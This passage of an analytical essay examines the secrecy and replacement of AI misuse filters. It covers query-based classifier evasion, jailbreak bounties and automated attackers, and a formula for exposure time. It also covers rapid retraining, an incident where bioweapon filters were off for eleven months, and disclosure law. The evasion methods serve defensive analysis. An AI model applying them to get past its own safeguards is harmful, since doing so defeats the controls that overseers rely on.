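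Knowing only the threshold would help an attacker little, because users never see the scores. Hiding it would not help the company much once an attacker had the weights. For several versions of the classifier, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, were refused, and anyone with the weights could repeat that calculation. A threshold is as small and as easy to change as a cipher key, but the company can't pick it at random, because each value blocks a different amount of legitimate traffic.

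The probe's weights apply to Claude's activations, which only someone with Claude's own weights can compute. A thief who stole only the probe therefore could not run it.

### Guard models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their classifiers' weights from the start. Meta did so in 2023 with Llama Guard, a language model trained to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. OpenAI did so in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

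OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes its rules as part of its input, so a company can change them without retraining the model. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* tells companies to bring their own categories, definitions and thresholds. A company can therefore keep its rules private even when the weights are public. But the rules are no more random than a word list, so they are not a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. An outsider could write a plausible version and expect the model to classify most content the same way.

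In March 2026 OpenAI published some rules too. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for the model. A developer who uses them unchanged has a filter whose weights and rules anyone can read. Like a published word list, it will still stop people who have not studied it, probably including most teenagers, but it protects much less against someone with a private copy.

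Accuracy, as well as publicity, limits these filters. In a test that applied several policies at once, OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an accuracy of 46.3 per cent for the larger model and 43.6 per cent for the smaller one. The scores are low partly because a verdict counts as correct only if the model judges the text correctly under every policy. A model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score about 47 per cent. Both models still did better than the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. But according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large sets of examples do better on complex tasks. A company that wants to change its rules within minutes may therefore have to accept a less accurate filter.

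### Learning a filter from its verdicts

An attacker with no inside information can still send texts and see what happens to them. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out how much an attacker can achieve this way against linear classifiers, which were then common in spam filters.

A linear filter adds up points for the words in a message and blocks it if the total passes a threshold. Suppose "winner" scores 2, "free" scores 1.5 and "meeting" scores minus 1, and the threshold is 3. A message containing "winner" and "free" scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 2.5, and the message gets through. The attacker doesn't know the points and learns only whether each test message arrives.

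Lowd and Meek asked how many tests an attacker needs to find a message that gets through with as few changes as possible, which does not require reconstructing the whole filter. If the filter's features can vary continuously, the attacker can find one that changes the verdict and measure the others against it to learn every weight as accurately as they like. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features.

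When a classifier's inputs are words that are either present or absent, deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. But an attacker doesn't need the answer, because Lowd and Meek found a procedure that needs only polynomially many tests and makes at most twice the minimum number of changes.

They tried the attack on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median run took between 9,000 and 261,000 tests, depending on the filter and which words the attacker could use. At one test a second, that takes two and a half hours to three days. The median number of words changed was between 10 and 34, and at least half the runs came within 17 per cent of the best possible result. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the verdict, which were 16.3 per cent of runs for one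 filter and 27.6 per cent for the other.

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the result to a wider family of filters, in which either the blocked or the allowed texts form a convex region, meaning one without dents. They again showed that an attacker can come close to the best evasion without working out where the boundary runs. How hard a classifier is to copy is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to evade.

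None of this carries over directly to a classifier built from a large language model. Lowd and Meek's procedure works because each word is worth the same number of points wherever it occurs, so what the attacker learns from one message holds for the next. In a large language model, a word's effect depends on the surrounding words and their order, so a measurement from one text may be useless in another.

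Changing the text also hurts someone attacking a chatbot more than it hurts a spammer. A spammer can add the word "meeting" to an advertisement with little effect on the advertisement. Someone who disguises a question about weapons still needs the chatbot to understand it and answer it well, and the answer must also get past the filter. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two disguises affected Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and to 32.3 per cent with the other. The gap between the two concerned them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

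Lowd and Meek also assumed that tests were free and unlimited and that the filter did not change. They left open whether what an attacker learned would still apply after the filter was retrained.

The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system is itself a linear classifier, but their procedure would not work on it without changes. A user can change the words of a request but cannot adjust one activation while holding the others constant. Users also see only whether the whole system lets the answer through, not the probe's own result.

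These differences make the attacker's work harder but not impossible. A filter that stops an answer partway even reveals more than a yes or no would, because the user can see where it stopped.

### What developers disclosed in late 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), confirms that Mythos's more permissive safeguards are the only difference. A user who got past Fable's filters would therefore have roughly what Anthropic otherwise gives only to organisations it has vetted.

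Anthropic names the protected subjects in broad terms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, says the extra safeguards prevent certain tasks in "high-risk, dual-use domains such as biology and cybersecurity". For the original Fable 5, *Behold Mythos!* lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). An attacker could have guessed most of this list and would learn the rest after a few refusals.

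Anthropic also publishes results. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, after a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the United States to impose export controls, the company introduced a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only the technique Anthropic already knew about, and outsiders cannot check it without the test set.

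Anthropic's research papers give more detail than its launch announcements. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final version combines two scores, weighting the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent. These proportions are of little use to anyone who cannot compute the scores, and Anthropic has not released the classifier's weights or the training examples.

Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its safeguards in general terms: training to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests, "additional protections against misuse" and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. In the model's system card, OpenAI adds that it monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for signs that the model is misbehaving, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI had been more specific about an earlier system for biology, in which, as Cunningham and colleagues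 quote it, a "fast, topical classifier" first decided whether a text was about biology.

OpenAI has been more open with weights than Anthropic. It released gpt-oss-safeguard, the public counterpart of a classifier it uses internally, but has not released the internal classifier.

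## Noticing a leak and replacing the filter

When a filter's secret gets out, its owner has to notice, build a replacement and install it in every copy in use. The German navy could change its Enigma settings in minutes, but it rarely knew when it needed to, because its investigators kept concluding that the cipher was secure. A trained classifier's secret usually gets out when someone finds a jailbreak, and so learns of a kind of request that the classifier lets through. It seldom gets out through a leak of the weights.

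### The exposed share of time

Suppose a secret lasts T days on average before it leaks. The owner then needs D days to notice the leak and R days to replace the secret everywhere. Each cycle has T safe days followed by D + R exposed days, so the exposed share of time is (D + R) / (T + D + R).

If T is 180, D is 60 and R is 30, the secret is exposed for 90 days out of every 270, or 33 per cent of the time. If the owner notices in 2 days and replaces the secret in 1, the share falls to 3 days in 183, or 1.6 per cent. An owner who improves only one of the two steps gets much less:

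| Days to notice (D) | Days to replace (R) | Exposed share when T = 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 33% |
| 60 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 30 | 15% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6% |

Each day taken to notice a leak adds as much to the time exposed as each day taken to replace the filter. Slow detection can still matter more, because replacement ends when the work is done, while an owner who never notices the leak stays exposed permanently. An owner who knows of a leak can also reduce the risk while building a replacement, such as by lowering the classifier's threshold or switching the service off.

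A routine replacement can end an exposure that nobody has noticed, as it apparently did for the first German weather book after 255 days. Suppose an owner replaces a secret every 30 days and never detects a leak. If T is still 180 and a leak is equally likely on any day, there is about a 15 per cent chance of one in a given month, and on average it will come near the middle of the month. The exposed share is then about 8 per cent, a quarter of the share in the table's first row, where the owner is slow to detect leaks. But this works only if each new secret is unrelated to the last, which is easy to arrange for a cipher key and hard for a filter.

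The formula is crude in other ways. It treats a filter as perfect before the leak and useless afterwards, and neither is usually true. It also measures the opportunity for harm rather than harm itself, since a leak does no harm if nobody dangerous tries to get past the filter.

### Looking for jailbreaks

AI developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find and report jailbreaks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of the company's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier public challenge had indicated how much work this might take. Of 339 people who got past a classifier on the first of eight questions, only four got past it on all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours each on average, a rate at which the top reward would come to $520 an hour.

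Rewards have since risen. Cunningham and colleagues offered up to $35,000 when they tested the successor system, with a bonus for especially detailed answers. By February 2026 Anthropic's maximum was $45,000. In July OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) became a permanent private programme, and its top reward doubled from $25,000 to $50,000. Higher rewards may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that they would sell for more elsewhere. Anthropic watches for the second possibility, because someone who can sell a jailbreak for more than the bounty has less reason to report it.

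A bounty also tests how well a developer's monitoring works, which Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists among its aims. The company knows which accounts belong to the testers, so it can check whether its monitoring detects their successful attacks. One kind of monitoring uses a larger classifier to review past conversations. It can be slower and more thorough than the filter because no user is waiting for the result.

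However, Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it had given this monitoring less priority for biological and chemical weapons because the results weren't "actionable enough". It was relying on outside testers, a bounty program that had averaged more than 100 active hackers a month, and contractors who watched forums and black markets. The contractors had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, which Anthropic acknowledged could mean that there were none or that the contractors hadn't got into the right places.

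Government institutes also test the filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute found blind spots that the company then fixed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels.

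Software may soon do much of this work. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The comparison tested eight questions on each of three generations of classifier. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

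A developer with such a tool can find many weaknesses before releasing a filter. An attacker with a similar tool could shorten T just as much, although the developer can decide how many attempts its own tool makes, while an outsider's account may be closed. The balance may already be shifting toward attackers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, mentions some evidence that getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

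### A filter that was switched off for eleven months

Bounties and test attacks reveal weaknesses in a filter that is running, so they could not have caught the failure that The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the company had no record of what the filter would have stopped.

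Anthropic was already regularly sending identical prompts to its own service and to the copies of its models on Amazon's and Google's clouds, to check that all of them blocked the same content. But it had not thought of the contractors' platforms as a risk, and it published its February report while the gap was still open.

Afterwards Anthropic had a model search every message people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. The exposure had therefore probably done no harm, but Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were now more likely. Similarly, if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, Mowshowitz would think there was a good chance they had avoided them rather than defeated them.

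In a second failure on the same platforms, some contractors used a flaw to get access to models outside their assigned work, including one that ran without the biological classifiers. The access lasted several weeks, until an outsider tipped Anthropic off. The company then contained the problem within 90 minutes. If "several weeks" means three, the problem went unnoticed for more than 99 per cent of the exposure, and even an instant repair would have barely shortened it.

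### Retraining within hours

Once a developer knows of a jailbreak, it can retrain its filter on a few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed this as an alternative to building a filter that nobody can break. They took six known kinds of jailbreak and simulated discovering each from as little as one successful attack. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations, together with harmless conversations, to adapt a filter in five ways.

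The best way was to retrain a classifier, a version of Meta's Llama Guard. After it had seen one example of each kind of attack, the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also tried variants that the filter had not seen. In one kind of jailbreak, for instance, the attacker writes the request in a cipher that shifts the letters, and the variant used Morse code. The success rate of the variants fell by a factor of more than 15. This was a large improvement, but the share of successful attacks that remained was about sixteen times as large as with the familiar versions.

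Another method had a language model write text patterns, similar to a flexible word list, that matched the known attacks. The patterns worked well on those attacks but much worse on the variants. A pattern matches an attack's wording, while a classifier trained on many imitations might learn what they have in common. Writing more imitations also helped a great deal, but using a better model to write them helped only modestly.

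Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer would detect successful attacks soon after they happened, but detection is the step that most often fails. Their figures therefore cover R but not D.

Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from its own earlier trials. It divided them by date, retrained a classifier on imitations of the earlier attacks, and tried it on the later ones. The later attacks' success rate fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless text, with false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

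Dividing the attacks by date makes this a better test than dividing them at random, but it is still an easy one, because the people who wrote the later attacks were trying to beat the old classifier and had never faced the new one. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an experiment on software repairs with AI agents, suggests how much an adaptive opponent can matter. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code.

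Some companies now retrain their deployed filters this way. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter run by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums. For each one, they write a description and gather at least 30 examples, and a model uses these to generate training data. People still decide whether an unfamiliar group of requests is a new kind of harm or a harmless change in what customers ask about.

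### How long repairs take in practice

In 2025 Anthropic expected to make most adjustments to its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but allowed weeks or months for attacks that required a new kind of defence. On that basis it predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

The formula gives how long repaired filters must last for this prediction to hold. Suppose the company notices a public jailbreak after one day and takes ten more to repair the filter. Repaired filters must then last more than 44 days on average to keep the share below 20 per cent, and more than 99 days to keep it below 10 per cent.

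By February 2026 Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the previous May, so the result was better than the prediction. It admitted, though, that the jailbreaks it had found privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". The prediction covered only jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search. These are the easiest for the company to notice, and a jailbreak that one attacker keeps private could have a much longer D.

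The response to the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a public example of a repair. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes.

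Nineteen days is much longer than the 40 minutes a new classifier can take, but some of that time went to reviewing the evidence with the government. Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone during those days, so nobody could use the jailbreak on it. Switching a service off eliminates the exposure but also cuts off every legitimate user. The danger in this case was probably small, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one did.

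Anthropic has since proposed a scale for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. It would score each one by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it. For ease of finding, a jailbreak already in circulation gets the full score, and one that a trusted tester has kept confidential gets zero. Anthropic can raise the final rating if there is no quick fix.

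### When a retrained filter is a fresh secret

A retrained classifier can have the same fault as the catchword procedure, which only shifted the old Enigma settings. Training involves some chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two classifiers trained on the same collection will differ in detail. A jailbreak that depends on such a detail, like an odd string of characters that brings the score just under the threshold, may well fail against the new version. But if the old classifier missed requests in a certain dialect because its examples contained none, a new one trained on the same examples will miss them too. Developers get closer to a fresh secret when they change what caused the errors, whether that was the examples, the rules, or what the classifier can read. Anthropic changed what its classifier can read when it switched to one that reads questions and answers together.

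Anthropic found that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing the weaknesses behind known jailbreaks may also stop some it has never seen. The overlap also helps attackers, because a blocked jailbreak is a good place to start looking for the next one. The American and British institutes built a system that improved attacks step by step, and it turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

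An inherited weakness shortens T in the formula. Suppose attackers need only 20 days to adapt an old jailbreak to the new filter, instead of 180 to find one from scratch. With D at 2 and R at 1, the exposed share rises from 1.6 to 13 per cent, even though the company responds as quickly as before.

Retraining can also undo earlier repairs. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical study of repeated attack and repair, assumes that every update blocks the reported attack and still blocks everything the old defence did. A word list meets the second condition as long as nobody deletes a word. A classifier may not, because training changes all its weights together, and an example that lowers the score of a harmless request can also lower the score of a harmful one. Developers can test each new version against old jailbreaks, but this only shows them when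 a repair has failed, and they still have to make it again.

### Copies that the developer cannot recall

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to disable the model for all its customers at once. Anthropic could do so because the model and its filters run on servers. A new filter can reach every user the same way, although some of those servers may belong to other companies. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds later.

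A filter inside a phone or a program changes only when the owner installs an update. Software companies have long had to allow for this. Under its policy *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a fix becomes available before publishing the technical details of a flaw it has found in other people's software. If users of a leaked filter take a month to update, the exposed share in the earlier example rises from 1.6 to about 15 per cent, however quickly the developer built the replacement.

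Some copies never get the update. If one device in ten keeps the old filter permanently, the average exposure across all devices will eventually exceed 11 per cent, even if the other nine update within a day. An old copy can also weaken the new filter, because an attacker who has both versions can compare them to see what the developer fixed.

Whether a filter can be replaced depends on who holds the copy. A company that downloads OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and runs it on its own servers can replace it for all its users at once, just as Anthropic can. But if a filter is meant to restrain the person who owns the device, that person can decline the update, and with a downloadable model they may be able to remove the filter. Anthropic counts the theft of its models' weights as a threat because the thief could run a private copy without any of the safeguards.

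Separate copies also let attackers use one jailbreak many times. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) examines Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions to guard an account and try to break into other players' accounts. A player whose defence fails can see the attack that beat it. After players changed their defences, the attacks that had breached them succeeded less often. But each repair protected only that player's account, and some players reused the attacks that had beaten them against other players. The study suggests telling victims which technique beat them without showing the full text, or holding the text back until they have changed their defence.

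## Whether publishing a filter's rules makes it safer

Outsiders who report jailbreaks shorten the time a weakness goes unnoticed. Publishing the filter's rules would make their work easier, but it would also help attackers. Kerckhoffs's principle leaves open whether to publish a design, and the answer depends largely on who would study it and how they would use what they found.

### The case for openness

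Hall and colleagues argue from experience in computer security that hiding a flawed system leaves the flaw in place, and an attacker may still find it by trial and error. An owner who keeps researchers away will probably learn of the flaw later than one who invites them in. Programmers call this idea Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

The American standards agency NIST chooses new ciphers through competitions in which every entrant must publish a full description and anyone may try to break the entries. Companies use the resulting ciphers even in products whose overall design they keep secret. A company can therefore publish the part that needs the most testing without publishing the rest.

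Open testing worked out less well for anonymised data. Organisations used to remove the names from census records or Netflix viewing histories and publish the rest, believing nobody could tell whose records they were. Around 2000, researchers began showing that they could identify people in such data. Experts had already voiced doubts, but Hall and colleagues write that organisations took the risk more seriously only after they saw working attacks. By then nobody could withdraw the data. Open testing was useful, but it would have been more useful before anyone relied on the method.

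Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's warning that open code is more secure only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the testing needed to find flaws, and some researchers have been told to cut parts of their findings.

### Searchers with a choice of targets

Park and Park turned one part of this argument into a mathematical model. In it, people search systems for flaws, which well-meaning searchers report and malicious ones exploit or sell. Each searcher picks one system to examine. Only closed systems carry a penalty for examining them, because the searcher must first work out how the system functions or may risk a lawsuit. The first searcher to find a flaw in a system wins that system.

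If several people examine the same system, the chance that searcher *i* wins is

p_i = w(s_i) / (w(s_1) + w(s_2) + … + w(s_n))

Here s_i is the searcher's skill, n is the number of people examining the system, and w is a weight that rises with skill. Three searchers with weights of 3, 1 and 1 would have chances of 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

In the model, malicious searchers are no more skilled than the others, but they tend to gain more from winning. A serious flaw can sell for "life-changing money", as one hacker put it in an earlier study that Park and Park quote. Someone who reports the flaw instead can usually expect a smaller payment and some professional credit.

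A closed system is worth examining only if you expect a large enough reward to justify the effort. Attackers are more likely to expect one, so they make up a larger share of those who examine it. Economists call this adverse selection, which also happens when expensive insurance attracts mainly people likely to claim.

### Two searchers and two systems

Suppose there are two equally skilled searchers, one open system and one closed system. Each searcher has a 20 per cent chance of being malicious, and neither knows which kind the other is. Finding a flaw is worth 10 to a malicious searcher and 3 to a well-meaning one, and examining the closed system costs 2. (Park and Park let skill vary, but equal skill keeps the arithmetic simple.)

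Suppose also that malicious searchers choose the closed system and well-meaning ones choose the open system. A malicious searcher then has the closed system to themselves 80 per cent of the time and an even chance of winning otherwise, so they win 90 per cent of the time. Their average gain is 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7. In the open system they would win 60 per cent of the time and gain 6. A well-meaning searcher gains 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from the open system but would gain 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 from the closed one. Nobody can do better by switching, so these choices form an equilibrium.

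A malicious searcher finds the closed system's flaw first whenever at least one of the two searchers is malicious, which happens 36 per cent of the time. If the owner opened that system and the searchers took one system each, the chance would fall to 20 per cent.

Openness does not win at every cost, however. This table assumes that both searchers follow the same strategy:

| Cost of examining the closed system | Malicious searcher first in the closed system | Malicious searcher first in the open system |
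|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 0% |
| 4.8 | 4% | 18% |
| 6 | 0% | 20% |

When the cost is 6, a malicious searcher would gain only 4 from having the closed system to themselves, but gains 5 on average from competing for the open one. Nobody therefore examines the closed system, and secrecy protects it completely.

Park and Park exclude this case by requiring the malicious searcher's reward to be at least twice the cost. They then prove that whoever finds the closed system's flaw is more likely to be malicious than whoever finds the open system's. This result can mean little in practice. At a cost of 4.8, which just meets their condition, everyone who examines the closed system is malicious, but a malicious searcher chooses it only one time in ten, and its owner is still better off than the owner of the open system.

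### What changes with many searchers

The main theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming there are enough searchers for nearly every system to have a winner. If an average of five people examine each system, the chance that nobody examines a particular one is below 1 per cent.

In this version the number of searchers is random, and there can be several open and closed systems that differ in value and in how hard they are to examine. Each searcher's motivation multiplies the value of whatever they win. A malicious searcher is more likely than a well-meaning one to exceed any given level of motivation.

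Park and Park prove that an equilibrium exists. Whenever anyone examines the closed systems, malicious searchers win more than their share of the value in those systems and less than their share in the open ones. For example, if 20 per cent of all searchers are malicious, they win more than 20 per cent of the value in closed systems.

A stronger result also requires that very high motivation be more common among malicious searchers than well-meaning ones by at least a fixed proportion, and that the average number of searchers be large enough. A well-meaning searcher is then more likely to win in any open system than in any closed one, and the reverse is true for a malicious searcher.

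The number of searchers needed depends mostly on how much more the malicious ones stand to gain. Park and Park calculated this number for one open and one closed system, with 20 per cent of searchers malicious. If malicious searchers' motivation is twice as high on average, between 6 and 28 searchers are enough, depending on the cost and the importance of skill. If it is only about 5 per cent higher, as many as 4,303 could be needed. These are cautious upper limits, so the true numbers may be much smaller. A popular chatbot surely attracts enough searchers, but a small company's filter may not.

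### How well the assumptions fit AI filters

Park and Park's model treats a flaw as harmless if a well-meaning searcher finds it first. That depends on the owner fixing the flaw, and the model leaves out repairs. Programmers can often remove a software bug completely, but a retrained filter may still have weaknesses closely related to the reported one. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that biosecurity is a better comparison for AI than computer security, because biological vulnerabilities are also hard to fix.

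A filter is also likely to have many weaknesses, and an attacker needs only one. Suppose it has ten unrelated weaknesses, and malicious searchers have the same chance of finding each one first as in the example, 20 per cent if the filter is open and 36 per cent if it is closed. They will find at least one first about 89 per cent of the time with the open filter and 99 per cent with the closed one. Openness still helps, but much less than with a single weakness.

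The model fits a list of banned words particularly badly. The list's owner already knows that synonyms get through, so outsiders have little to discover. Publishing the list also tells every reader which words to avoid. Outsiders can still report words that the filter shouldn't block, as the programmer in the fashion industry could have done with Copilot's list. The model fits a trained classifier better, because the classifier's owner doesn't know where all its mistakes are.

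The main theorem requires that examining open systems be no burden for at least some well-meaning searchers. If it is even a small burden for everyone, the result may fail for very large numbers of searchers, although Park and Park expect it to hold for realistic ones. Ordinary filters probably meet this condition, since people find gaps by accident. But someone testing a weapons filter must know enough chemistry or biology to recognise a dangerous answer, and may lose their account for asking. Publishing the weights would remove the risk to the account but not the need for expertise.

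Malicious searchers plausibly gain more when a filter protects against hacking, because they can use what they learn to steal. Although money is a poor measure of how much someone wants an answer about weapons, a person planning an attack might want one more than any researcher wants a bounty. Such people are presumably rare, but that matters less because the theorem depends on who is most motivated. The model leaves out people who post jailbreaks online for amusement or prestige, and so inform the company and its attackers at the same time.

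AI tools are making flaws in software easier to find, and developers are struggling to fix them as quickly. Park and Park think this could strengthen their result, because well-meaning people have less reason to search if nobody acts on their reports, which widens the gap in rewards. But it also makes it less useful for well-meaning people to find a flaw first, because their report protects nobody until a developer acts on it.

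### The case for keeping rules secret

Secrecy does less harm when a filter doesn't depend on it. Suppose a company's main filter stops 95 out of 100 dangerous requests, even from people who know how it works, and a secret word list stops half of the rest. On average, 2.5 requests get through while the list is secret and 5 after it leaks. If the company had only the list, 50 would get through while it was secret and as many as 100 after it leaked. Hall and colleagues object to relying on secrecy in this way, but they don't ask companies to disclose every detail.

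Hall and colleagues also describe a difficulty for which they know no good parallel in computer security. Goodhart's law, a saying from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a company publishes the measurements its AI system relies on, people will adjust their behaviour to suit them, and the system may become less useful. But outsiders can't properly analyse a system without knowing what it measures. Hall and colleagues see benefits in disclosure but don't resolve this conflict.

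In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) challenges Kerckhoffs's principle. He compares security to poker, where players hide their habits as well as their cards. The cards are the keys, and the habits are the way a system works. A defender who follows Kerckhoffs's principle in effect assumes that the enemy knows the habits and that only the cards are secret. Pavlovic argues that a defender can do better by studying the attacker's habits and hiding their own.

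He illustrates this with a game in which two players with equal forces push against each other's borders. A defender who only reinforces the border loses, because the attacker can see where it is weakest. A defender who gives up a little ground can watch the attacker's moves inside it and eventually wins, if they started with enough territory. An AI company might similarly give harmless answers to a user it suspects while its staff study the user's method, but this works only if the user doesn't realise what is happening.

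Pavlovic acknowledges that the game favors the defender too much, because the attacker takes every bait. He also warns that profiling causes false alarms and drives attackers deeper into hiding. An AI company that gave false answers to people it wrongly suspected would mislead legitimate researchers, as Fable 5's invisible safeguard could have done.

Pavlovic's other idea is that some attacks are easy to carry out but hard to devise, even for someone who can read all the code. He proposes measuring the work needed to devise an attack from a description of the system, but he does not show how to build a practical system that is secure in this way. Although he presents the idea as a form of obscurity, it is a reason to worry less about publication, because the protection does not depend on hiding the code. AI tools that are good at devising attacks would weaken this protection.

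Some rules are dangerous to publish even if they don't help anyone get past the filter. Suppose a filter has to distinguish ordinary laboratory work from the production of a toxin. A vague rule would block too many chemists, so the developers might name the exact step at which the work becomes dangerous. Anyone who read the rule would then learn which step mattered. That is a fact about the toxin, so the developers couldn't change it as they could change an exposed key, and replacing the filter wouldn't make it secret again.

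### What California and the EU let companies withhold

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's summary written before the governor signed the bill, gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They can meet both requirements without publishing their filters' rules.

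Developers can also redact what they publish. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law as enacted, the redactions must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Public safety seems the best ground for withholding a rule that describes a hazard. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full text for five years. The redaction clause does not itself require the developer to show that text to the state.

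CSET describes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as voluntary guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under the July 2025 text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), these companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards if published, but the summary of a model report must still describe the safeguards in general terms.

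The EU's AI Office, however, gets the model report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. It normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, and can ask for a detailed description of the safeguards. After a serious incident, the company must also report any way someone got around the safeguards.

Under both sets of rules, a company with a robust filter has a weak case for redaction because it would lose little by publishing the filter. If the filter is fragile, the company can truthfully say that publication would endanger the public. Companies therefore have the best case for keeping secret the filters that most need outside scrutiny, which makes it important that someone outside the company can read the full text. The EU code provides for this more clearly than SB 53. But the public learns more about what is missing under SB 53, since the code's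 provision on published summaries doesn't require companies to explain what they removed.

Giving the text to a regulator creates another place it can leak from, as giving a codebook to another ship did. California's law addresses this risk for the reports the state collects on companies' internal use of their models by limiting access to staff with a specific need to know.

### Publishing part of a filter

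A company can publish the principles behind a filter and withhold the thresholds. The principles probably help well-meaning people more than attackers, who already know what they want. Testers can use them to tell which answers count as failures, and users can cite them to complain when a harmless request is refused. Outsiders can also object to the principles. They could have objected much sooner to WhatsApp's instruction not to recommend a regulator if the company had published it.

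Withholding a classifier's threshold may add little protection, but withholding a threshold for counting suspicious behaviour can add more. Suppose a company reviews any account that triggers five refusals in a day. An attacker who knows this will stop at four. If the company instead picks a number from 3 to 8 at random for each account every day, an attacker who stops at four has a one in three chance of a review each day, and about a 98 per cent chance of at least one in ten days. The company could publish the whole procedure except the day's number, which would work much like a cryptographic key. Random thresholds are practical here because a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't block the user.

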